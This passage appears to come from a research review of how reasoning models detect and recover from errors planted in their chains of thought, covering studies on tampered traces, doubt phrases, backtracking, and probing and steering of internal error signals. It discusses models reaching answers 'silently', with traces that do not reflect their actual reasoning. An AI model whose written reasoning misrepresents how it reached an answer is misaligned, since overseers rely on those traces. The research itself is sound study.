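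$$\frac{16p}{16p + 2(1-p)},$$

counting only the successes in which the model noticed within its trace. This gives 77% if $p$ is 0.3 and 89% if $p$ is 0.5. The sample is small, but it suggests that this model usually recovered from an irrelevant thought once it had noticed it. What it lacked was spontaneous detection.

The failed instruction to re-check doesn't rule this out, because it warned about mistakes, and a trace about the wrong question may not contain any. The detection test asked whether the reasoning addressed the given question, but neither of the two cues did.

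The detection scores may not show that models recognized a thought as irrelevant. The first tenth of a trace usually doesn't solve any question, so a model could correctly answer "no" for a short irrelevant thought without comparing its topic with the question. Yang and colleagues also didn't report how often models wrongly rejected relevant thoughts under the same prompt.

For incorrect thoughts, the models did poorly on both tests, so the gap between the two is much smaller. They accepted correct reasoning far more reliably than they rejected incorrect reasoning, the same bias towards approval that Kumaran and colleagues found. They were also much worse at judging wrong solutions than at solving the same questions from scratch. The prompt may have contributed to this by telling them not to solve the question themselves. One of Luo's strongest students found the error quickly by solving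 the problem independently.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces of four large reasoning models and tested whether the models could tell. Models warned that their trace might have been altered usually did only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Models that were not warned did no better than chance.

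The models did much better when they were told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step. They found the step in 42.5 to 89.5% of traces on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These results measure whether models detect tampering, but a model can discard an irrelevant step without identifying it as inserted.

How often a model spontaneously remarks on an error is also a poor guide to how often it recovers. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word while the model was still writing. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." The 19 models tested remarked on the odd word in 1 to 46% of replies and gave the right answer in 12 to 48%. Phi-4 remarked on it in 1% of replies and Qwen2.5-14B in 46%, but both answered correctly 48% of the time. The questions were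 simple and factual, so answering correctly often took little reasoning.

### Interventions on a model's own correct reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues, who had rerun BIG-Bench Mistake on newer models, objected that Yang's test resembles an attack on the prompt because it uses none of the model's own reasoning on the question. In their main experiments, they took correct traces from nine models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and cut each at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length. They then changed the trace in one of seven ways and let the same model continue.

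One problem is to find a two-digit number $N$. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times $N$, so $500 + N = 9N - 12$ and $N = 64$. The table shows the seven interventions, with examples from this problem where useful.

| Intervention | What changes |
|---|---|
| Another model's step | A different model writes the next step, correctly |
| Paraphrase | A model rewrites the whole trace so far in other words |
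| Random characters | Stray characters make the last step unreadable |
| Wikipedia text | A paragraph about slavery in the United States replaces the last step |
| Wrong step | A model adds a step that is meant to be wrong |
| False fact | A model adds an invented rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 |
| Unrelated opening | A sentence about bias in machine learning replaces the last step |

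Von Recum and colleagues used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They counted a model as robust if at least five of its eight continuations of an altered trace reached the right answer. By this measure, models recovered almost perfectly in most conditions. Recovery was generally better in larger models and worse after early interventions.

On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into a model's reasoning, letting the model write a paragraph of its own between them. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models still reached the right answer about 99% of the time, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% with one wrong step to 46% with five.

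In another experiment, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun. For these problems, recovery depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which had started it. The strong QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's altered traces. The smallest model recovered on only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's altered traces, about the same as the 65% with its own.

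Two features of the method make recovery look easier than it may be. First, scoring by majority hides occasional failures. If each continuation has an 80% chance of being right, at least five of eight will be right about 94% of the time. Second, some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been correct. In the published example for the two-digit problem, the "wrong" step gives the new number as both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct and only restates the problem.

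Models often wrote much more text when recovering. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the model's own reasoning 53 to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. Inserting a wrong step added only 9 to 32% for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote at least four times as much after every kind of change, even when the added step was correct, so recovering from errors does not alone explain its extra text.

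### Doubt phrases

After an intervention, models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to check whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after irrelevant or misleading insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

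Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased traces expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their own sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention and made most models' traces much shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery.

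The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Paraphrasing changed the entire trace up to the cut, while the other interventions changed or added a single step, so something other than the missing doubt may have lowered accuracy. Another language model checked the paraphrases and judged that 7% of the mathematics traces and 8% of the logic traces did not match the original reasoning. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer than in those that did not. Models also expressed doubt about good steps. In the two-digit problem, one model responded to another model's correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on.

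Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly by appending "Wait" to the intervention on the logic problems. This improved recovery from wrong steps and false facts by about one point or less, leaving little gain because the models already recovered from most of them. When the intervention was an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the trace, "Wait" improved recovery by 20.5 points. The gain shrank to between 6 and 7 points for insertions late in the trace.

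Some models may not need "Wait" added to their reasoning because they already produce it themselves. In Tsui's experiments with planted errors, it was QwQ-32B's most common first word, opening 38 to 77% of its continuations, depending on the type of error. QwQ also gained the least of the models when von Recum and colleagues added the word.

### Why the two studies disagree

Recovery in von Recum's study was not near-perfect everywhere. Adding "Wait" raised scores by 20.5 points on logic problems with an early unrelated opening. Since a score cannot exceed 100%, the models must have averaged at most 79.5% on these problems without it. Of the seven interventions, the unrelated opening is the closest to Yang's short irrelevant thoughts, so the two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions.

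Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, provide the missing comparison by varying where the irrelevant text appears. They took the first fifth of a model's trace for one question and inserted it into the same model's correct trace for another. They added the phrase "Wait. Let me think" to make the change of subject look like the model's own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three R1-Distill models on 200 mathematics questions that each of the 15 models in the study had solved in eight out of eight attempts.

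| Share of own trace before the insertion | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0 | 48.5 | 21.0 |
| 20% | 66.0 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 40% | 64.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| 60% | 67.0 | 82.5 | 90.5 |
| 80% | 62.0 | 80.5 | 88.5 |

The largest of the three models did worst when the irrelevant text came first and best when it came after 60% of the model's own reasoning. The first row resembles Yang's finding and the last two resemble von Recum's, although all the rows use the same models and type of text. The rows differ mainly in how much of its own reasoning the model has to return to.

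Models tend to begin a trace by restating the question. Li and Goyal suspected that this restatement anchors later reasoning, so they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original trace left in place. The 32-billion-parameter model's score in the first row rose from 21.0% to 74.5%, even though the question was already in its input. But keeping that paragraph hardly changed QwQ-32B's average, and it lowered several models' scores when the insertion came late.

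It made little difference whether the inserted text came from the model being tested or from another model. When Li and Goyal took the irrelevant text from other models, most scores changed by less than 4 points, and the largest change was about 8. Napa and colleagues found that models detected changes to another model's trace about as well as changes to their own. Von Recum's use of the model's own trace probably matters because the trace contains correct work on the right question, not because the model wrote it.

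The amount of inserted text also matters. Von Recum's interventions usually replaced or added one step, while Yang's could be a full trace that ended with a final answer. Li and Goyal doubled the length of the irrelevant text on a separate set of questions. When the text was inserted at the start of the trace, doubling it lowered recovery from 24.0% to 11.6% in the smallest R1-Distill model and from 38.4% to 25.6% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The 32-billion-parameter model's recovery rate was already low and went from 8.4% to 10.8%. This may explain why the disadvantage of larger models shrank in Yang's study as the inserted thoughts got longer.

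Von Recum used only problems that every model had solved, which also makes recovery more likely. Li and Goyal's 200 shared questions had a similar restriction, and recovery on them averaged 75% across the 15 models and all positions. Recovery averaged 54% on questions chosen separately for each model, including some that the model solved in only a few of its eight attempts. Distraction doesn't explain all of that drop, because a model that often fails a question will sometimes fail it even when it returns to the question after being distracted.

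Neither size nor general ability reliably predicts recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models, averaging 82.6%, but recovered on only 33.4% of the shared questions, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered on 98.4%. Training seems to account for much of the difference. Models that Li and Goyal trained only on AM-Thinking's correct traces also recovered worse than models trained on other teachers' traces. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points, possibly because it gave them practice with failed reasoning.

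Li and Goyal inserted only irrelevant text, but starting with flawed reasoning about the right question also lowers accuracy. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored about 20 points lower on a subset of AIME 2024 when it continued from a short, flawed beginning. Giving the model access to reasoning from parallel attempts reduced the gap to about 8 points.

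*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models' own mistakes. In one geometry problem, a model wrongly assumed early on that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. In the rest of such traces, models tended to justify the early assumption instead of revising it. Cutting the trace before the assumption and prompting the model to derive the step again often prevented this.

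Cutting out the mistake makes the task easier, as in Tyen's backtracking experiments. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found that in more than 20% of failed traces, at least one alternative continuation from the last valid step succeeded. These continuations left out the mistake, so they don't show that the models could have recovered with it still in their input.

### Bypassing a wrong step and correcting it

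A model that reaches the right answer after an inserted error may have corrected the error, or it may never have used the wrong step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without comment.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's correct solution, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. They measured how often the model responded with silent bypass, self-correction, or error propagation. In silent bypass, the model ignores the changed step and gets the right answer. In self-correction, it explicitly identifies the inconsistency and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the changed step to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model without reasoning training.

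| Test | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On grade-school mathematics, Gemma almost always recovered, but its output hardly ever mentioned an error. Gemma seems to have recovered mainly because the problems were easy. When Jia and Mu made the same kinds of numerical change in a harder arithmetic task, error propagation rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. Making the changes larger had little effect by comparison.

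This affects how to read von Recum's results, because a model that can reliably solve a problem may reach the right answer after an intervention by ignoring the changed step. Near-perfect recovery on such problems is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would correct a mistake on a problem at the edge of its ability. The doubt phrases show that von Recum's models often reacted to the insertions, but not that their recovery depended on reacting.

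A 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had much lower error propagation than Gemma on MMLU (2.7%) and BIG-Bench Hard (16.8%), but not on GSM8K (5.1%). Reasoning training probably helped, but the comparison is not exact because the changed steps for R1-Distill came from the explanation it writes after its reasoning trace. This may have made them easier to ignore.

The distinction between bypass and self-correction is also much less certain than it appears in the table. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations, and it labelled between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silent bypass, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators mostly agreed with the labels it gave under the instructions that were strictest about what counts as a correction, so the self-correction figures in the table are probably too high.

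Error propagation is a more stable category because it requires a wrong final answer, but human annotators still found a rate of only 24% in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, where the original labels gave 44%. This is higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero), so error propagation is still more common on harder tests, but the difference between tests is smaller than under the original labels.

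### Backtracking bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied what happens when a model doubts its own mistakes, without inserting any text. They collected 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems and used the same model to score each line for backtracking. A line backtracks if it retracts a conclusion, questions an assumption or redoes a derivation. They grouped backtracks into a burst if each began within 500 words of the one before.

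Wrong traces contained more backtracking than correct ones. On the 2024 problems, about 98% of wrong traces and just under 80% of correct ones had at least one moderately strong backtrack. The first came after a median of about 3,500 words in wrong traces and 2,500 in correct ones. Wrong traces averaged four bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with 1.2 in correct traces. The difference was especially large in the last twentieth of a trace, where a line was about five times as likely to contain a backtrack if the final answer was wrong.

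The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, though it was weaker on graduate-level science questions. A model can therefore succeed after an early, isolated correction, but repeated late backtracking tends to accompany failure. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models failed only because they did not notice that something was wrong.

Harder problems probably produce both more backtracking and more wrong answers, and the main comparisons pool all the problems together, so they don't show that backtracking causes failure. Wrong traces were also more than twice as long, with a median of about 14,900 words on the 2024 problems compared with 5,800 for correct ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi partly addressed the difference in length by comparing traces at the same relative position, such as the last twentieth, but this doesn't make the problems equally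 hard.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret a single burst. The problem requires finding the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $n^4 + 1$ is divisible by $17^2$. Qwen tried numbers of the form $2 + 17t$ and reached an equation with no solution. It identified a contradiction with a theorem and flagged its expansion of $(2+17t)^4 + 1$ as a possible source of the error. The expansion was wrong because Qwen had written 16 in place of $2^4 + 1 = 17$.

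Qwen's final answer was 134, but the right answer is 110. Since $134^4 + 1$ is divisible by $17^2$, the model probably fixed the slip and then failed to find the smaller solution. The trace counts as a failure with a burst of backtracking, even though the backtracking may have corrected the slip.

Bursts were also of limited use for predicting which traces would fail. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained a filter to discard unpromising traces using only the text written so far. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of the traces for the 2024 problems, but this raised accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.5%. Among completed traces, a filter based on bursts kept about half, of which 77.8% were correct. Discarding every trace longer than 10,000 words kept more traces, of which 82.9% were correct.

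## Error signals inside the model, 2025 to 2026

A reasoning trace can show that a model backtracked without showing why, and if the model recovers silently, the trace doesn't show the recovery at all. So researchers have looked inside models for signals that an answer is wrong, and tested whether those signals lead to repairs. The signals are common, but attempts to use them to repair a model's own mistakes have mostly failed.

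### Probing, patching and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for that token, called its activation, and adds to those numbers. Parts of a layer called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can record activations and change them while the model runs.

Probing only records them. Researchers collect the activations $h$ for many right and wrong answers and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

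$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out high for the wrong ones. (The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.) If the probe works on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also be reading something that merely goes along with mistakes, such as a hard question, or a quirk of the labels. Jia and Mu trained a probe to tell apart silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. It was 99.9% accurate when keyword rules supplied the labels, but 75.0% accurate after a language model relabelled the same cases.

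Activation patching tests for causes. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads an input on which it shows the behaviour of interest, such as flagging an error, and researchers save its activations.
2. It reads a similar input on which it doesn't show the behaviour.
3. It reads the second input again, but researchers replace one activation with the saved one.

If the behaviour comes back, that activation is enough to produce it in that setting. The reverse test, ablation, replaces an activation with an average. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that activation.

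Steering adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations as the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction is often a probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations in two conditions.

Suppose two numbers in an activation both rise when an answer is wrong, but only the second affects whether the model revisits the answer. A probe can detect the error from either number, but steering the first won't make the model revisit its answer. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable error signal, because the researchers may have picked the wrong direction or layer, or steered so strongly that the output became incoherent. A successful intervention is stronger evidence that the model has such a signal, but steering can also work by making the model more likely to flag everything, including correct answers, so false alarms matter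 here too.

### The validation gap

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximation of patching to study how four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) check a sum. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to classify the solution as valid or invalid. The invalid solutions had an error in either the sum or the final statement.

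A model got credit only if it judged both the right and the wrong version of a problem correctly. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so about 60% of the time, and a related model trained for mathematics did so about 99% of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts largely to a small set of attention heads in the lower and middle layers. These "consistency heads" compare the digits in the sum with the digits in the final statement, without checking the addition.

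Such heads should miss an error that a solution makes twice, and they did. On solutions like "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12% because it called most of them valid. The other three models also did badly, although all four predicted the right sum every time they had to supply it themselves. This kind of error is probably common in a model's own work, since a model that has written 16 will usually keep using it.

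A probe suggested that the models didn't use the right sum because it becomes available only after the check is over. The probe could read the sum only from the upper layers, but the consistency heads are in lower layers, and information can't move from upper to lower layers while the model processes a single token. Bertolazzi and colleagues worked around this by taking the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on consistent errors rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on errors in the sum alone.

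This is good evidence that these models had the right answer but did not check against it. The evidence comes from single-digit additions with planted errors, so it may not hold for larger models or longer reasoning. If it does, it would help explain why writing out a check is useful. A model that redoes a sum in its trace adds the new result to its input, where the lower layers can use it.

### How Gemma judged and revised its trivia answers

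Kumaran and colleagues studied a larger model's own errors. They told Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 not to reason, and it answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. They then showed it each answer again and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it its verdict and asked for the answer it now believed to be right.

Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong answers (30.8% according to the paper's appendix) and 2% of its right ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both groups, about a third of the changes produced the right answer.

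Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The accounting identity from the first section shows roughly where the 3.7 points came from. This is a calculation from the paper's rounded rates, with the success rate set at one-third:

- Flagged wrong answers added 24.5 × 0.32 × 0.97 × ⅓, or about 2.5 points.
- Endorsed wrong answers added 24.5 × 0.68 × 0.27 × ⅓, or about 1.5 points.
- Right answers that Gemma spoiled must have cost the remaining 0.3 points or so.

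More than a third of the repairs therefore came after Gemma had labeled the wrong answer correct. Better detection and better repair would have helped about equally. The net gain would have been about 7.6 points if Gemma had flagged all its wrong answers and repaired the extra ones at the same rate, and about 7.7 if its revisions had succeeded twice as often.

The balance was very different on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kumaran and colleagues focused on the 3,395 neutral items because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the others. The rows in points were again calculated from the published rates.

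| | Trivia | Neutral MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 32% | 66% |
| Right answers flagged | 2% | 45% |
| Success rate when revising flagged wrong answers | about 33% | 90% |
| Gained from repairs | 4.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Lost from right answers spoiled | 0.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Net gain | 3.7 points | 6.7 points |

Gemma was much worse at telling right from wrong on these items, with a d′ of 0.53 compared with 1.67 on trivia. It still gained more, because nearly every wrong answer that it flagged and changed came out right. Rejecting one of three labels leaves only two, whereas rejecting a trivia answer leaves almost everything open. (Across all MNLI items, the gain was only 2.3 points.)

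### The signal after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether Gemma judges its answers using the same signal that produced them or a partly separate evaluation, as in Fleming and Daw's model of human confidence. If it uses the same signal, the probabilities it gave to its answer tokens should determine which errors it flags. Among its wrong trivia answers, those probabilities predicted which ones Gemma flagged no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while its stated confidence predicted them with an AUROC of 0.74.

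A probe did even better, at 0.96. It read the activation at the line break right after the answer, before Gemma reached the request to verify, so the verdict was already largely in place by then.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a model using only its generation probabilities could never conclude that it was wrong, since its answer is by definition the one it found most probable. That would be true if there were two possible answers, but in open trivia the most probable answer might have a probability of only 20%, and a model could reasonably infer that it was probably wrong. The measured AUROCs are better evidence for a separate evaluation than this argument is.

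Patching showed that the signal affects the model's ability to detect errors. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at layer 30, brought d′ back to 0.89. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. At some layers, ablating both hurt detection more than ablating the last answer token alone.

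The same experiment shows that a successful probe doesn't prove that the activations it uses affect detection. Probes could also predict the coming verdict from activations at two later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect on detection.

The evidence about repair is much weaker. None of Gemma's outward signals predicted which revisions of wrong trivia answers would succeed, and combining them gave an AUROC of 0.475. The probe at the line break predicted success only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614. Its AUROC was 0.68 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.86 for Gemma on the neutral MNLI items.

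Detection and repair also seem to rely on different information. A probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on MNLI worked well on trivia (0.93), but one trained on trivia did not work well on MNLI (0.59). Probes for successful revision did not transfer in either direction (0.55 and 0.48). This makes sense if a model has a general way of detecting a bad answer but can replace it only when it knows the subject.

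The patching experiments tested detection only, so they don't show whether the repair signal has any effect. The first prompt also told Gemma not to reason, but its second answers often contained reasoning. Gemma may therefore have corrected some of the wrong answers it had endorsed simply because it was working through the question for the first time.

### Silent recovery from planted errors

In the first section's example, a model read 3 + 4 = 6 in its trace and still gave the right answer. That example came from a larger test by Phan and colleagues. They had GPT-5 write solution openings that each ended in a calculation error, using problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. Four reasoning models then continued from these openings.

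On the grade-school problems, three R1-Distill models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right answer in 55 to 78% of cases even though their traces ended in a wrong conclusion. They corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. On MATH-500, the rate of these silent recoveries was 41 to 59%. Qwen3-4B made most of its recoveries openly, correcting 43% of the grade-school errors and 82% of the MATH-500 errors in its trace.

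This ability almost disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model finished 17.5% of its ordinary grade-school traces with a wrong conclusion and gave a right answer after 1.9%, so it recovered from about 11% of its wrong traces. Across the four models and two tests, the share ran from zero to that same 11%. (The models made so few mistakes on MATH-500 that some of these shares rest on about ten traces.)

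Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a "hidden critique ability", by which the model detects and fixes the error without mentioning it. They hid the question to test whether the model was instead solving the problem again as it wrote its final answer. With only the faulty trace to work from, the largest R1 model still recovered silently on 67% of the grade-school problems, compared with 74% when it could see the question.

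That test is inconclusive, because the trace often contained the numbers from the question. In their example, it included the facts that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four. The model could add these to get 7 without noticing that the trace gave 6. Silent recovery stayed as common or became more common when they ended the trace immediately after the planted error, which also suggests a fresh calculation. This would also explain why the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes, since they had already failed at those problems once. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because recovery persisted on new, unpublished problems.

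Phan and colleagues then built a steering direction, the critique vector, from the difference between the models' average activations after faulty traces and after correct ones. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped all four models find errors in solutions by people and other models, by about 5 points on the ProcessBench test set. Qwen3-4B also became somewhat more likely to reject correct solutions, so part of its gain may come from flagging errors more readily.

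Steering had little effect on ordinary problems with no planted errors. It raised accuracy in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test, lowered it in 2, and left it unchanged in 7. The largest gain was 6.6 points on AIME 2025, which is two problems out of 30. The next largest was 5.2 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but that model's unsteered score was 57.7% in this experiment and about 96% in an earlier one, so the gain is hard to interpret.

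### Backtracking with no text

Some models do much of their reasoning without writing it down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run its activations through the same block of layers many times before producing a token. The model was trained with varying numbers of passes, so Cui and Ye could read off the answer it would have given after each one.

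Cui and Ye gave a model 260 multiple-choice questions, with 25 orderings of the options for each, and let it run for 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes and a different answer later took over, led for at least three passes, and became the final answer. One question asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. The model first favoured "fish" and then switched to the right answer, "echinoderm".

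The model backtracked in 32% of runs. In 72% of those runs, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in runs with a backtrack. If that difference is relative, the model was right in about 39% of the other runs.

The abandoned answers suggest that the model starts with a superficial match and then improves on it. But the runs with and without backtracks involved different mixes of questions, so comparing them can't show that backtracking raised accuracy. The model could also switch answers without anything like detecting a mistake, because later passes could outweigh an early lead, as later votes do in Rabbitt's committee.

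### A strong probe and four failed interventions

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether an error signal could repair reasoning. They trained probes on the activations of nine models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, solving competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

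In one solution, the model worked out that 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly amount. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe estimated a 93% chance that the solution was wrong.

Other models had weaker signals. In cross-validation on the 100 training problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B. The AUROC of the smallest model's probe fell from 0.92 on those problems to 0.72 on new ones.

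Much of the signal may also reflect problem difficulty. Yuan and colleagues checked this by sampling several solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions still scored higher, by 0.55 standard deviations across 18 problems. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. The difference was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B and not significant for an R1-Distill model.

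The probe could predict failure from the first reasoning step alone with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier using only the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model internally represents errors that don't show in its text. But the classifier used only word frequencies, and a stronger one might have found more signal in the same text. If the mistake comes later in the solution, the first-step signal predicts that the attempt will fail rather than detecting the mistake, and it may not help identify what to fix.

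They tried to use the signal in four ways:

- **Steering.** Subtracting the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the model and strength.
- **Choosing among attempts.** With 12 solutions per problem, picking the one with the lowest error score gave Qwen2.5-3B 62% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 75%, and at least one solution was right for 88% of problems.
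- **Retrying.** Asking the model to review every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to review only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.
- **Patching.** Mixing in activations from a correct solution, in equal parts, cut accuracy from 65% to zero for Qwen2.5-3B and from 33% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that can read a fever but not cure it.

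The retry result is weaker evidence than it appears that repair was the weak step, because the model also had to detect its own mistakes. The researchers knew which answers were wrong, but the prompt only asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors it found. Qwen2.5-3B started at 60%, so a gain of one point means that it fixed only about 1 in 40 of its mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how many of the others it failed to detect and how many it detected but failed to repair.

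The probe may have failed to choose among attempts because it mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. Such a probe would do well on a mixed set of problems but poorly on 12 solutions to the same problem. A patch that reduces accuracy to zero has probably made the text incoherent, so the result is weak evidence about whether the error signal affects reasoning.

In the patching experiment, however, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The published percentages could come from as few as 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works, but it does make "all four failed" too strong.

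Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a much cleaner task. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, a solution might start with 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then reach 10 × 50 − 75. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers knew exactly when the model had gone wrong and needed to backtrack.

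Probes could detect whether the target was still reachable and predict whether the model would eventually succeed. For eventual success, the AUROC was above chance early on and reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then used three methods to derive steering directions, including one that directly optimised for correct final answers, but none consistently improved the model's reasoning.

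### Why some interventions work

The successes and failures look less contradictory when sorted by what the researchers were trying to change and by who had made the mistake.

| Study | Source of the mistakes | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Planted | Detection | Up about 81 points |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The model | Detection | d′ restored from 0.09 to 0.89 |
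| Tsui | Planted | Repair | From 2% to as much as 31% |
| Phan and colleagues | Planted | Repair | From 77% to nearly 90% for Qwen3-4B |
| Jia and Mu | Planted | Repair | No effect with one direction; about 25% of cases changed with eight |
| Phan and colleagues | The model | Accuracy | Between −1 and +7 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model | Accuracy | Between −6 and +4 points from steering |
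| Nwadike and colleagues | The model | Accuracy | No consistent gain |

Researchers have changed models' detection of both planted errors and their own by intervening on activations. These interventions have also led models to repair more planted errors, but have not reliably done the same for the models' own mistakes.

The likely reason is that planted errors usually fall on steps the model can already do, which also explained why training on synthetic errors gave poor results. Pushing the model to recheck can help with these errors, but it can't supply an answer the model doesn't have. For example, Tsui's direction made Llama treat its own text more like a user's, which helped it use arithmetic it already knew. These comparisons cross different models, tasks and methods, so the pattern is suggestive rather than established.

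*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the subject without being prompted. Some internal features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic text. Others, linked to words such as "mistake", became more active only as the correction approached. This is the order one would expect if an error signal led to the correction. But the model recovered in all 146 episodes, so they can't show how often the same features are active when no correction follows.

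Software can use an error signal to decide when to intervene, even if the signal can't repair the mistake. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a predictor of failure to choose which GSM8K solutions to interrupt. An intervention called "Hmm" lowered accuracy by 36 points when applied to every solution, but by only 0.6 points when applied only to those the predictor had flagged. Another intervention, which prompted the model to take a further step, fixed 26 of 90 flagged wrong solutions and made 14 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 12. The other 64 detected errors remained uncorrected.

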